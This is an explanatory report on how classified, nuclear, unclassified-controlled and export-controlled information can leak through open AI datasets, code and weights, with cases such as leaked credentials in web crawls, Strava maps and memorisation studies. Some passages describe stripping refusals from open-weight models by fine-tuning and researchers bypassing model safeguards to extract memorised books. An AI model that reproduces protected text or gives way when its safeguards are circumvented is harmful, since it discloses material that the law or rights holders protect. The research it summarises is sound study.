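# Leaks of controlled information through open AI releases, and the national security case for restricting them

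## What counts as controlled information, and what does an open AI release make public?

An open AI release makes an AI model, the data behind it, the code that built or runs it, or any mix of these available for anyone to download. Companies, universities and governments publish this material so that others can check it, adapt it and build on it. Some of it may include controlled information, meaning facts, documents and designs whose spread the law restricts to protect national security or another interest. This is usually accidental. A developer may train a model on far more text than its staff could read, and that text can include a restricted document.

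"Controlled information" is an umbrella term with no legal force of its own. The four American legal categories that matter most here are classified information, Restricted Data, controlled unclassified information and export-controlled technical information. They differ in who decides that something is restricted, and in whether the restrictions can apply to a private person who has never dealt with the government.

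### Four kinds of controlled information

Ordinary classification rests on a presidential order. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which federal regulations still cited in mid-2026, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", which belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials to whom they have delegated it. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The subject must be on a list that includes military plans, intelligence sources, cryptology and weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected damage is neither serious nor exceptionally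 grave, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

A hypothetical example is the date a warship will leave port for an operation. A navy office produced it, it concerns military operations, and an official could easily describe the harm if an enemy learned it early. The information may be worthless a month after the ship sails, so the official must set a date or event for declassification at the outset.

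This order applies only to information the government owns or controls, so text that an AI company writes with no government involvement cannot be classified under it, however sensitive. The company can still hold a copy of something the government classified.

In the United States, nuclear weapons information has been controlled by statute since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, traces the practice to 1940, when physicists began withholding their own papers before the government asked them to. One of those papers reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which made graphite a good material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, but they never had enough of it for their key experiments. The German programme might have gone differently if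 they had seen the American figure.

The Act's category is Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or moved to another category. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification rules on it. The government does not have to own the information. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify, in writing, information that a private person generated without any government contract. Lawyers call this reach the born-secret doctrine.

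The definition is wide, but the regulation also lists areas that officials should generally presume to be open, including basic physics, general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made, and generic weapons effects. Information that remains secret can be quite mundane. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009) highlights one fact that the department declassified in 2001: manufacturers make gas centrifuge rotors on mandrels (spindles or metal shafts).

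Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is one of the four categories. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) defines it as information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The definition excludes classified information, as well as anything a private body keeps in its own systems that did not come from the government or from work done for it. An authorised holder, who may be an official or a contractor, designates an item as CUI by matching it to a category in a registry that the National Archives oversees.

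The centrifuge fact comes with a harmless example of this kind of restriction. The Energy Department marked its 169-page list of declassified information "Official Use Only", and the public did not see the list until the Federation of American Scientists filed a freedom-of-information request. That marking predates the CUI programme, which replaced the varied labels that agencies had used. Under the present rule, answering a freedom-of-information request does not automatically end the control on an item. The agency has to release the item through its official public release process.

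Two sets of regulations control the export of technical information. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover "technical data". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data* defines this as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, such as blueprints, drawings, plans or instructions. The definition excludes basic marketing descriptions and general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department administers, cover items with both civilian and military uses and use the term "technology" for the controlled information. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency, reproduces the EAR definition, which covers information necessary for the development,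 production or use of an item, in any form, including formulae, models, manuals and speech.

The two departments write the control lists, but no official marks this material as controlled, so whoever holds it must work out whether a list covers it. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted in 2026 that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

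An AI laboratory may export controlled information without sending anything abroad. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release can be a conversation, or a look at equipment that reveals how it works. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that passing infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States may count as sending it to China. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. A laboratory with international staff can therefore make a deemed export before it publishes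 anything, if a foreign colleague opens training data that contains controlled technology.

### Why a leak does not end the secrecy

Leaked classified information remains classified in law even when it is on the internet, because the Obama administration's order provides that an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything. In June 2013, as newspapers were publishing a new wave of classified documents, the Defense Department reminded its staff in a memorandum that such information "remains classified and must be treated as such", and forbade them to download it on unclassified government systems (Aftergood, 2013, *DoD Warns Employees of Classified Info in Public Domain*).

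Restricted Data follows the same principle, except that the Energy Department will consider declassifying information if a disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. The nuclear part of the Code of Federal Regulations bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming that something in the open literature is secret, or even that it is accurate, because the confirmation could do more damage than the original text. A developer who finds a suspicious passage in a dataset therefore cannot find out whether it is secret by asking someone with a clearance.

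WikiLeaks alone published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. A program that collects web pages for training treats these documents like any other pages unless someone programs it to do otherwise. Leaked text remains classified, although a further copy may do less harm once the text is public. Both sets of export control rules, by contrast, have exclusions for information that is already published.

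Control also applies to the information itself rather than to the file. The nuclear regulation defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", as distinct from the medium that holds it. It defines classified matter as anything, physical or electronic, that contains or reveals classified information. Nobody wrote these definitions with neural networks in mind, but they are broad enough to cover a model from which a user could extract classified information.

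### Data, weights and code

To build a language model, developers break a collection of text into small units called tokens, trillions of them for a large model, and run a training program that adjusts a very long list of numbers until the model predicts the text well. These numbers, called weights, determine the model's behaviour, according to a 2024 report by the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The model also needs code, some to train it and some to run it. The underlying algorithms are mostly public already, and SIPRI considers them so general that they would rarely count as specific to any controlled item. Training data can be more specific, because someone has often selected and labelled it for a purpose.

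AI releases vary in how open they are. In the most closed arrangement, a developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send questions and receive answers. An open-weight release lets recipients run and alter the model on their own machines, but it may not include the training data or code. Other developers add code and documentation, and a few publish the data too. A developer can also give weights only to vetted researchers, or release components in stages so that there is time to find problems. Some attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though the NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce. The label "open" can also mislead, because a company may publish a base model and keep the finished product built on it closed.

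Publishing a model's training data exposes every document in it, including any that are controlled, but it also lets outsiders search for those documents and report them. If the developer releases only the weights, outsiders cannot read the training data. They can only look for signs of a controlled document by prompting the model and studying its answers.

### Why a release cannot be taken back

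A company that finds a mistake in a closed model can change the model, filter its answers or cut off a customer. Publishing the weights removes those options. Anyone who has downloaded the file can pass it on, and taking it down from the original site doesn't remove copies elsewhere. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users' computers send pieces of a file to one another. The NTIA chose this release as its example because BitTorrent's design prevents any single party from controlling distribution.

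Safeguards are also unreliable once a model's weights are released. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by training it a little further on new examples, known as fine-tuning, and then distribute the altered version. This takes far less money, skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. Users of closed models also find phrasings that get around refusals, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but the operator of a closed model can watch for this and respond. Open-weight models run on the user's own or rented machines, which provides privacy that hospitals and banks value but prevents the developer from seeing how the models are used.

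Practical limits affect how far a release spreads. Most files posted online attract no attention, and a very large model needs data-centre hardware, so authorities can direct takedown requests to the data centres that run it. These limits do little to protect a secret, because an adversary needs only one copy of the model and may have to run it only once.

### Leaks and tools

The claim that an open release endangers national security can mean two different things. One is an information leak, in which the release discloses something the law protects. The other is capability diffusion, in which the release gives other people a useful tool, whether or not it contains protected information.

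A clear case of a leak predates the present AI era. In the 1990s, American agencies declassified large numbers of old records under an earlier executive order and unintentionally released some nuclear weapons information with them, even though the records had passed through an official process. Congress required an account, which the U.S. Department of Energy provided in *Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999). (Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. It is information, mainly on the military use of nuclear weapons, that officials have moved out of the stricter Restricted Data category.) The department examined about one and a half million more pages for a later report.

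Mixtral is an example of diffusion. Everyone who downloaded it, including rivals, received a working general-purpose model that they could adapt as they liked. This would be true even if its training data contained no controlled information.

The two complaints require different evidence and different remedies. To establish a leak, someone has to identify a protected item and show that the release contains or reveals it. The natural remedy is to remove that item before release. To establish harmful diffusion, someone has to show that the model lets an adversary do something they could not already do with tools from elsewhere. Neither deleting secret documents from the training data nor proving that it never contained any would address that complaint.

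If an arms manufacturer trains a model on its own test data to improve a missile's guidance, the weights may themselves be information required to build a controlled item, and publishing them would disclose that information along with the tool. SIPRI observes that many arms producers commission or curate proprietary data in this way. Most of the public argument is about general-purpose models, which are further from this case.

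The simplest way for controlled information to escape through an open release is direct publication, when a restricted document, drawing or piece of source code is included in the dataset or code repository, where anyone can read it. Information can also escape through memorisation. A model may store some passages of its training text closely enough to reproduce them, so releasing the weights alone can reveal a document that the developer never published.

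The remaining route is assembly, in which a model combines individually harmless items into something sensitive. Classification law has long recognised this problem, which it calls compilation. The Obama administration's order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for secrecy and is not revealed by any single item. In a hypothetical case, a catering contract, a road closure notice and a set of job advertisements together show where a military unit is about to move. A model trained on all three might make the connection for a user who asks the right question. A search of its training data for classified documents would find nothing, because each of the three was lawful to publish.

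## What has leaked through published datasets and code?

Direct publication of controlled information is rarely intentional. Publishers may have collected material in bulk without reading it, or shared a link that gave access to more than they realised.

The well-documented accidental leaks mostly involve passwords, office messages and soldiers' jogging routes. Researchers have also deliberately put leaked diplomatic cables into AI datasets.

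### Web crawls

Developers take much of their training text from web crawls, which are collections of pages saved by programs that follow links from one page to the next. Common Crawl, a free public archive that many developers use, adds pages without anyone reading them first. Its December 2024 edition held 2.67 billion pages from 47.5 million hosts.

Crawlers also collect documents. One public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, consists of PDF files taken from Common Crawl. A sample row contains the agenda of a February 2017 student council meeting at McGill University, which the crawler copied in January 2023. If the students deleted the agenda from their website, the dataset would still contain the text. A maintenance manual that a defence contractor left on a public server could enter a dataset in the same way.

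The row also records the original file's web address and the exact time it was copied. Dataset builders often keep this metadata (information about a file that travels with it) so that other people can check where a text came from. But an address can show which organisation held a document, and a photograph may contain the coordinates of where it was taken, even if nothing in the picture reveals the location.

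Web crawls can also pick up leaked documents. In November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing 251,287 American diplomatic cables, of which 15,652 were classified Secret, according to Defence IQ's *'Cablegate'*. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues, 2016) describes how the site stored them as static web pages, which are the easiest kind for a crawler to copy. Outsiders cannot check how many of these pages are in the training sets that companies keep private.

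### Passwords and access keys

Programmers sometimes write a password or an access key directly into a web page or a piece of code. An access key is a string of characters that authorizes a program to use a service. The key is not usually controlled information itself, but it may give access to controlled information.

Leon (2025), a researcher at the security company Truffle Security, reports in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* how many working credentials the company found in the December 2024 Common Crawl archive. The team divided the archive, about 400 terabytes of compressed data in 90,000 files, among 20 servers. Each server ran the company's scanning program, which looks for strings that resemble credentials and tests them against the service they belong to. The team counted only the credentials that the service accepted.

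The scan found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in every thousand. About 63% of the credentials appeared on more than one page, and one key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Nearly 1,500 were keys for Mailchimp, an email marketing service. An attacker could use these keys to impersonate a company or steal its data. The total is a minimum, since the archive contained far more strings that looked like credentials but that the program could not verify.

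Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl, although the title of the post suggests that it searched the training data of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Leon acknowledges that the team had no access to proprietary datasets and chose Common Crawl because popular models train on it. Developers usually filter a crawl before using it, removing duplicates and low-quality pages. Many also keep only the text that a visitor would see, which would remove a lot of these keys, because programmers had placed them in the underlying HTML and JavaScript. A filtered training set might therefore contain far fewer credentials than the raw archive. The scan cannot show how many would remain, or whether a model trained on a key could later repeat it.

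The method also wouldn't work for most controlled information. A scanner can test a password by trying to log in with it, but no comparable test exists for a missile drawing.

A leaked password or key is also easier to deal with than a leaked blueprint, which its owner can't cancel. Cancelling a key makes every copy useless, including those in old archives. Truffle Security helped the companies whose customers had leaked the most keys to cancel or replace several thousand of them. It decided against writing to some 12,000 website owners, partly because its messages might look like spam.

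A later scan by the same company found keys that had been harmless when programmers published them. For years Google told developers that the keys they used to put maps on their websites were not secret. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that when a developer switched on Google's Gemini AI service in the same project as a map key, that key could start working for Gemini too. Anyone who copied it from the web page could then reach files the owner had uploaded to Gemini. The team found 2,863 such keys in the November 2025 Common Crawl archive. One key the team tested, on the website of a Google product, had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed.

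Google first replied that the behaviour was intended. After the team sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug in December 2025 and began to restrict the exposed keys. A reviewer who checked those web pages before publication would have been right to approve them. In the same way, an innocuous list of part numbers becomes sensitive if someone later publishes the document that explains what the parts are for.

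### The Microsoft storage link

The best-known accident in an AI repository happened at Microsoft. Its AI researchers had published image-recognition models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with a link for downloading the files from Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage service. The link included a "shared access signature", a signed code that gives anyone with the link certain rights over stored files. The link's creator chooses which files it covers, what visitors may do with them and when it expires.

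The link opened the entire storage account, though the researchers could have limited it to the models. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the problem, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the link exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. The link also let visitors change and delete files, so an attacker could have replaced the models with versions that ran malicious code on the computers of people who downloaded them.

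The link first appeared in July 2020 and was due to expire in October 2021. The day after the expiry date, someone at Microsoft extended the link to 2051. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, so the account had been open for almost three years.

The mistake was hard to see from inside the company. Azure still displayed the storage account as private, and administrators have no list of these links because the user's own browser generates them. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that its system for finding such links in its public repositories had detected this one, but that the company had wrongly treated the finding as a false alarm.

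Microsoft described milder damage than Wiz did. It said that the data came from two former employees, no customer data had been exposed and its other internal services were not at risk. These statements are compatible with what Wiz found, since two people can exchange messages with several hundred colleagues. Neither company reported finding controlled information or said whether anyone else had used the link before Wiz did.

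A defence contractor could make the same mistake with worse results if it kept export-controlled drawings in the same storage account as a public model. Wiz recommends a separate account for anything an organisation intends to share, which would limit the damage from a badly configured link. Trend Micro, also a security company, found another Microsoft link of this type in the public installation file for a Windows program, dating from September 2023. That link allowed anyone who had it to read, write and delete files.

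### Maps, photographs and locations

A dataset can reveal military sites even if it contains no military documents. In 2017, Strava, an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of its users' activity that combined trillions of location points. Strava had more than 27 million users at the time. In January 2018, Nathan Ruser, a student at the Australian National University, noticed that American bases in conflict zones stood out clearly on the map.

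The map combined everyone's routes, so one person's run in New York's Central Park disappeared among millions of others. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) explains that on a remote base, a single soldier's patrol route could be visible. Fortune (2018) noted that in some war-torn regions, soldiers and aid workers were almost the only people likely to wear expensive fitness trackers, so almost any activity there was a clue to their presence. Users could opt out of sharing their data, but many soldiers evidently had not.

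Accounts differ on how much of this was secret. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal*, which presents Ruser's explanation, refers to secret bases and classified information from many countries. But Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available material, found that local reporters had already described most of the "secret" locations, such as a missile command headquarters in Taiwan. Satellite images also showed most of the sites. The map added details of how people moved around inside a base and how often, which an attacker might value more than the location of the fence.

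The data was also patchy. Thousands of Russian soldiers had passed through a large camp near the Ukrainian border, but the map showed very little activity there because few Russians used the app. One suspicious pattern in the Nevada desert turned out to be the site of the Burning Man festival.

The problem returned on 13 March 2026, when a sailor on the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle publicly posted a seven-kilometre run on Strava. The post revealed the ship's position in the Mediterranean, Task & Purpose reported. President Macron had already announced that the carrier group was moving to the region, so only its exact location was secret. Le Monde published its discovery six days after the run, according to The Maritime Executive's *Fitness App Reveals Location of French Carrier Strike Group* (2026). The ship had time to move before then, but an enemy watching Strava could have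 seen the run as soon as it was posted.

Fixed bases do not have that protection. Iranian missiles and drones have damaged at least 20 American military sites in the Middle East since a conflict began in February 2026. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, Vandermeersch (2026) examined four of the largest on Google Maps. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, he found labels on the main headquarters and a gym, both of which Iranian strikes destroyed. Visitors' reviews of the gym indicated when it was busiest. He confirmed the headquarters label by comparing the satellite view with a photograph, published by the American military, of soldiers posing outside the building.

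This does not prove that Iran used the map. The experts Vandermeersch consulted thought such information could have helped with targeting, but said Iran would have had other sources. News organisations have reported that Russia gave Iran intelligence, including satellite images. Separately, Satter (2026) wrote for Reuters, in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*, that the Pentagon has received reports of adversaries targeting American forces in war zones with location data that is sold commercially, unlike the map labels, which are free.

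None of these was an AI release, but developers build image recognition and mapping datasets from the same kinds of material, and a set of labelled photographs with coordinates could similarly expose a base. The Camp Buehring case is also an example of compilation, since a label, a publicity photograph and a gym review are each innocuous alone.

### Leaked cables in AI datasets

The closest thing to a confirmed case of classified text in a public AI dataset dates from August 2026. For *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), based at a research institute in Pakistan, collected more than 100,000 diplomatic cables from a WikiLeaks library to train software to recognise sensitive documents. They posted 16,000 of the cables for anyone to download. Of these, 8,387 had carried labels ranging from Limited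 Official Use, which restricts circulation without classifying a document, to Secret with a ban on showing it to foreigners. They did not publish a count for each label.

Before posting the cables, the researchers deleted the letters that mark each paragraph as secret or confidential, sentences that stated a cable's classification, and repeated notices about distribution. They had a good scientific reason to do this, because a simple program could sort the original cables by classification with 99% accuracy, largely by spotting the markings. Its accuracy fell to about 86% when it had to judge from the content. But anyone who copies the text into a larger collection without the accompanying labels will have classified cables that no longer look classified.

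It is unclear how many of the cables are still secret. The paper gives the library's size as 251,287 cables, exactly the number in the 2010 leak. Those cables remain legally classified unless the government has declassified them. But the library also contains more than 1.3 million State Department cables from 1973 to 1976, according to infoDOCKET (2013). MuckRock's *Can federal employees read WikiLeaks in private?* also describes already declassified State Department cables that WikiLeaks republished. The 16,000 cables could include some of these.

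Researchers had used the leaked cables before. For their 2016 study at the University of Colorado, Alzhrani and colleagues assembled 10,706 cables from the embassies in Baghdad, London, Berlin and Damascus, of which they counted 6,092 as Confidential and 1,671 as Secret. They called the material "formerly classified", although the leak had not declassified it. DataTonic's *Dark Thoughts*, a Hugging Face collection updated in September 2024, also lists a dataset of about 34,600 entries called "cablegate-pdf-dataset", though the name alone does not confirm what the files contain.

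All these people knew they were collecting leaked cables, which WikiLeaks had put online years earlier. Adversaries could already get the cables, so the datasets probably added little harm beyond making the text easier to process.

### Accidental cases and why they may go unreported

One web search for classified files on Hugging Face found no confirmed case of accidental publication. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the search was limited to one site and did not separately cover controlled unclassified information or export-controlled material. Those are probably easier to publish by mistake because more people handle them.

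There is also reason to expect such cases to stay out of public view, because governments avoid confirming that leaked documents are real. When WikiLeaks published files on the CIA's hacking techniques, a CIA spokesman said the agency does "not comment on the authenticity or content of purported intelligence documents", as Truthdig's *WikiLeaks Publishes Thousands of Documents on Alleged CIA Hacking Techniques* reported. According to MuckRock, the National Archives drafted a press release about the State Department cables, stressing that the material had been in the public domain for years. A day later, after talking to the State Department, it replaced that line with a statement that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that the cables were authentic, declassified records.

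The people best able to recognise classified documents have good reason not to look for them. After the leaks of 2010, most federal agencies blocked WikiLeaks on their computers. Staff who read the documents at home risked breaking the law if they could reasonably assume the material was classified. An official who finds a suspicious cable in a public AI dataset is in much the same position. Agencies have not handled the leaked documents consistently, however. The Securities and Exchange Commission once answered a freedom-of-information request by handing over nearly 3,000 pages it had downloaded from WikiLeaks.

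A volunteer outside government who sees a drawing of a valve has little chance of knowing that it belongs to a missile unless the drawing carries an official marking. The organisation that published the file may know, but it has an incentive to remove the file quietly and avoid questions from regulators. Microsoft published its account of the storage link only after an outside company had found the link.

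## How much of its training data can a released model give back?

A developer that publishes only a model's weights may still give away passages that the model has memorised. Researchers say a model has memorised a passage when its weights give the exact wording an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage. Cooper (2026) notes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that people often use the two words interchangeably, although a model can memorise text that no practical prompt will bring out. Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale who has co-written much of the recent research on the subject.

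### Why models memorise some passages

A model can usually predict the next token from general patterns. For example, a model that has learned English grammar can make a fair guess at the end of a sentence it has never seen. But when the same passage appears hundreds of times in the training data, the training program adjusts the weights towards that exact wording each time. A larger model also has more capacity to store the passage.

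Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured these effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, using GPT-Neo, a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights. They gave each model the start of passages from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the number of times a passage appeared in the training data, and with the length of the prompt. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after seeing 50 tokens and 65% after seeing 450.

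Those percentages are high because the researchers deliberately included many heavily repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of its whole training set. They also ran the test on GPT-2, an older family of models trained on different text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The difference is a fair measure of how much GPT-Neo had memorised, beyond what any decent model could guess.

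Later work on multilingual models has found mostly the same pattern. *Shared Path* (2025) reports that longer prompts and larger models generally led to more memorisation, although the largest model in one family was an exception.

The effect of repetition is the most relevant to controlled information. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduced text that appeared only a few times in the training data, but sometimes did. Removing duplicates before training therefore reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it.

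### The standard test

To test for memorisation, researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data and give the model the first 50 (about 37 English words). They count the passage as memorised only if the model produces the next 50 tokens verbatim. Several large developers publish results from this kind of test when they release a model.

The test needs a long match because a good model can predict short stretches of text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes the training data. The study compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data with 5,000 from entries that postdate it. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the passages it had trained on. It also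 succeeded on 1.84% of the newer passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

This is a problem for controlled information, because the sensitive part of a document may be a single dimension or radio frequency, only a few tokens long. A model that outputs the right number may not have memorised it.

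### Repeated tries

Most testers use greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable next token. The model then gives the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt reveals nothing new. For ordinary users, the program usually picks at random among several probable tokens, so they can ask again and may get a different answer.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the token the model ranks first, can miss a passage the model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a model reproduced the first 36 tokens correctly but then ranked the correct token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. With random sampling, the model would produce the whole passage in 16.2% of tries.

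They therefore proposed measuring the chance of success over many tries. Suppose that one try reproduces a passage with probability q. The chance that it fails is 1 − q, and the chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 0.001, a thousand tries give about a 63% chance of at least one success. An even chance takes 693 tries, and a 90% chance takes 2,302. At 50 tokens each, those 2,302 tries produce about 115,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A person with the weights could generate that much text cheaply and unobserved, whereas the operator of a closed model could limit the number of requests.

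Someone who holds the weights can calculate q without making the tries. At each step a model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The tester runs the known passage through the model once and multiplies together the probabilities it gave to the 50 tokens that actually came next. For q to reach 0.001, the geometric average of these probabilities must be about 0.87, so the model must give almost every token a probability close to 1. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text of the answer, so they cannot do this calculation.

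However, the calculation only works for someone who already has the passage, so it is more useful to an auditor checking whether a model has memorised a particular secret document than to a spy who wants to read it. The spy has to generate text and recognise the secret when it appears.

The calculation can also identify memorised passages that nobody will ever extract. In a separate experiment, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on whole books. For each book, they used a newer one by the same author, which the model could not have seen, to find how high a probability a passage could reach through ordinary prediction. They counted passages above that threshold as memorised. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 tries. The highest threshold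 they found for any book was a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand tries per second, extracting a passage with that probability would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Researchers found that a model had memorised almost none of the novel *Killer Instinct*, although it was in the training data. A document's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model can reproduce it. Under the nuclear regulation's definition of classified matter, though, weights could arguably "contain" a passage that the model will never reproduce.

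### What recent experiments recovered

The standard test also doesn't count a passage that differs from the original by one comma. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (March 2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues developed a way to count slightly altered copies that takes less computation. They allowed up to five token changes in a 50-token passage, and counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001.

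When OLMo 2 32B was tested on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data, the usual test, exact matching with greedy decoding, found 0.61% of the passages. Allowing for random choice raised the figure to 1.42%, and allowing small changes as well raised it to 2.57%. The rates for 5,000 passages from after the training period stayed near zero, so the increase was not simply due to a looser standard. The usual test had missed about three-quarters of the passages the model could reproduce.

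Model size made a much larger difference with a famous novel. The number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, to 4,324 in the 70-billion version. Many of the altered copies differed only in spelling or in the spacing around a dash. Small changes could be more serious in a technical document. A wrong digit in a repair manual could make a measurement useless, but the method would count it as one change, the same as a misplaced comma that leaves the information intact.

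Some models can reproduce much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) reports attempts to recover 13 books from four 2025 commercial models. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but the other two models complied with a direct request.

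Open weights make it easier to extract training data. Ahmed and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a short piece of the opening of a Harry Potter book and recovered the entire book almost word for word. They could do this partly because they controlled how the model chose each token.

These results are close to a worst case. The researchers mostly picked books they knew Llama had memorised heavily, and they reported their best runs. Even so, most of their experiments with commercial models recovered 10% of a book or less. The internet also holds a great many copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it, and few restricted documents have circulated nearly as widely.

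After training a model on bulk text, developers usually post-train it on a smaller set of selected examples, such as questions with good answers. Companies often regard this set as a competitive asset and keep it secret. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested whether such data can be recovered from open models. They used OLMo 2 and a reasoning model called Open-Reasoner-Zero because the developers of both had published their post-training data, so the researchers could check their results against it.

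Researchers generated a million samples from a 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 and looked for the closest match to each among the post-training examples. A comparison of character strings found very little matching material, while software that compares meaning found at least ten times as much. In one case the model reproduced a maths question and its answer but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. The text comparison scored this at 0.70 out of 1, too low to count as a copy, while the meaning comparison scored it at 0.99.

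The researchers then trained a smaller model on about 930,000 recovered examples. It performed about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the original data, but was clearly worse at following detailed instructions. Open-Reasoner-Zero also repeated some of its training questions verbatim. This surprised the researchers because post-training had rewarded the model for correct answers and had not directly trained it to reproduce the questions.

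A match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than 50 identical tokens. A model trained on thousands of maths questions may write a new one that happens to resemble an old one, and the researchers set the similarity threshold by eye. But the broader measure may be the right one for controlled information, because an accurate paraphrase of a restricted design can disclose as much as a quotation, and a reviewer who searches only for matching text could miss it.

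### Fine-tuning and hidden text

Developers often train models not to recite their training data, but fine-tuning can undo this. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. When given summaries of passages from other books, the models produced some verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone also led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, which the models must have learned before fine-tuning.

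The paper's most quoted finding is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper argues that this measurement is invalid. It counts any run of five matching words and adds up the matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt. A capable model working from a detailed summary would produce many such runs without having memorized the book. He also objects that the researchers did not run the full procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches occur without memorization.

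The paper's own breakdown supports much of his criticism. In the tests on other authors, 76.6% of the words counted as recovered were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But the long runs are hard to explain without memorisation, and some books had many of them. Runs of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text from earlier training, and says previous work had already established this.

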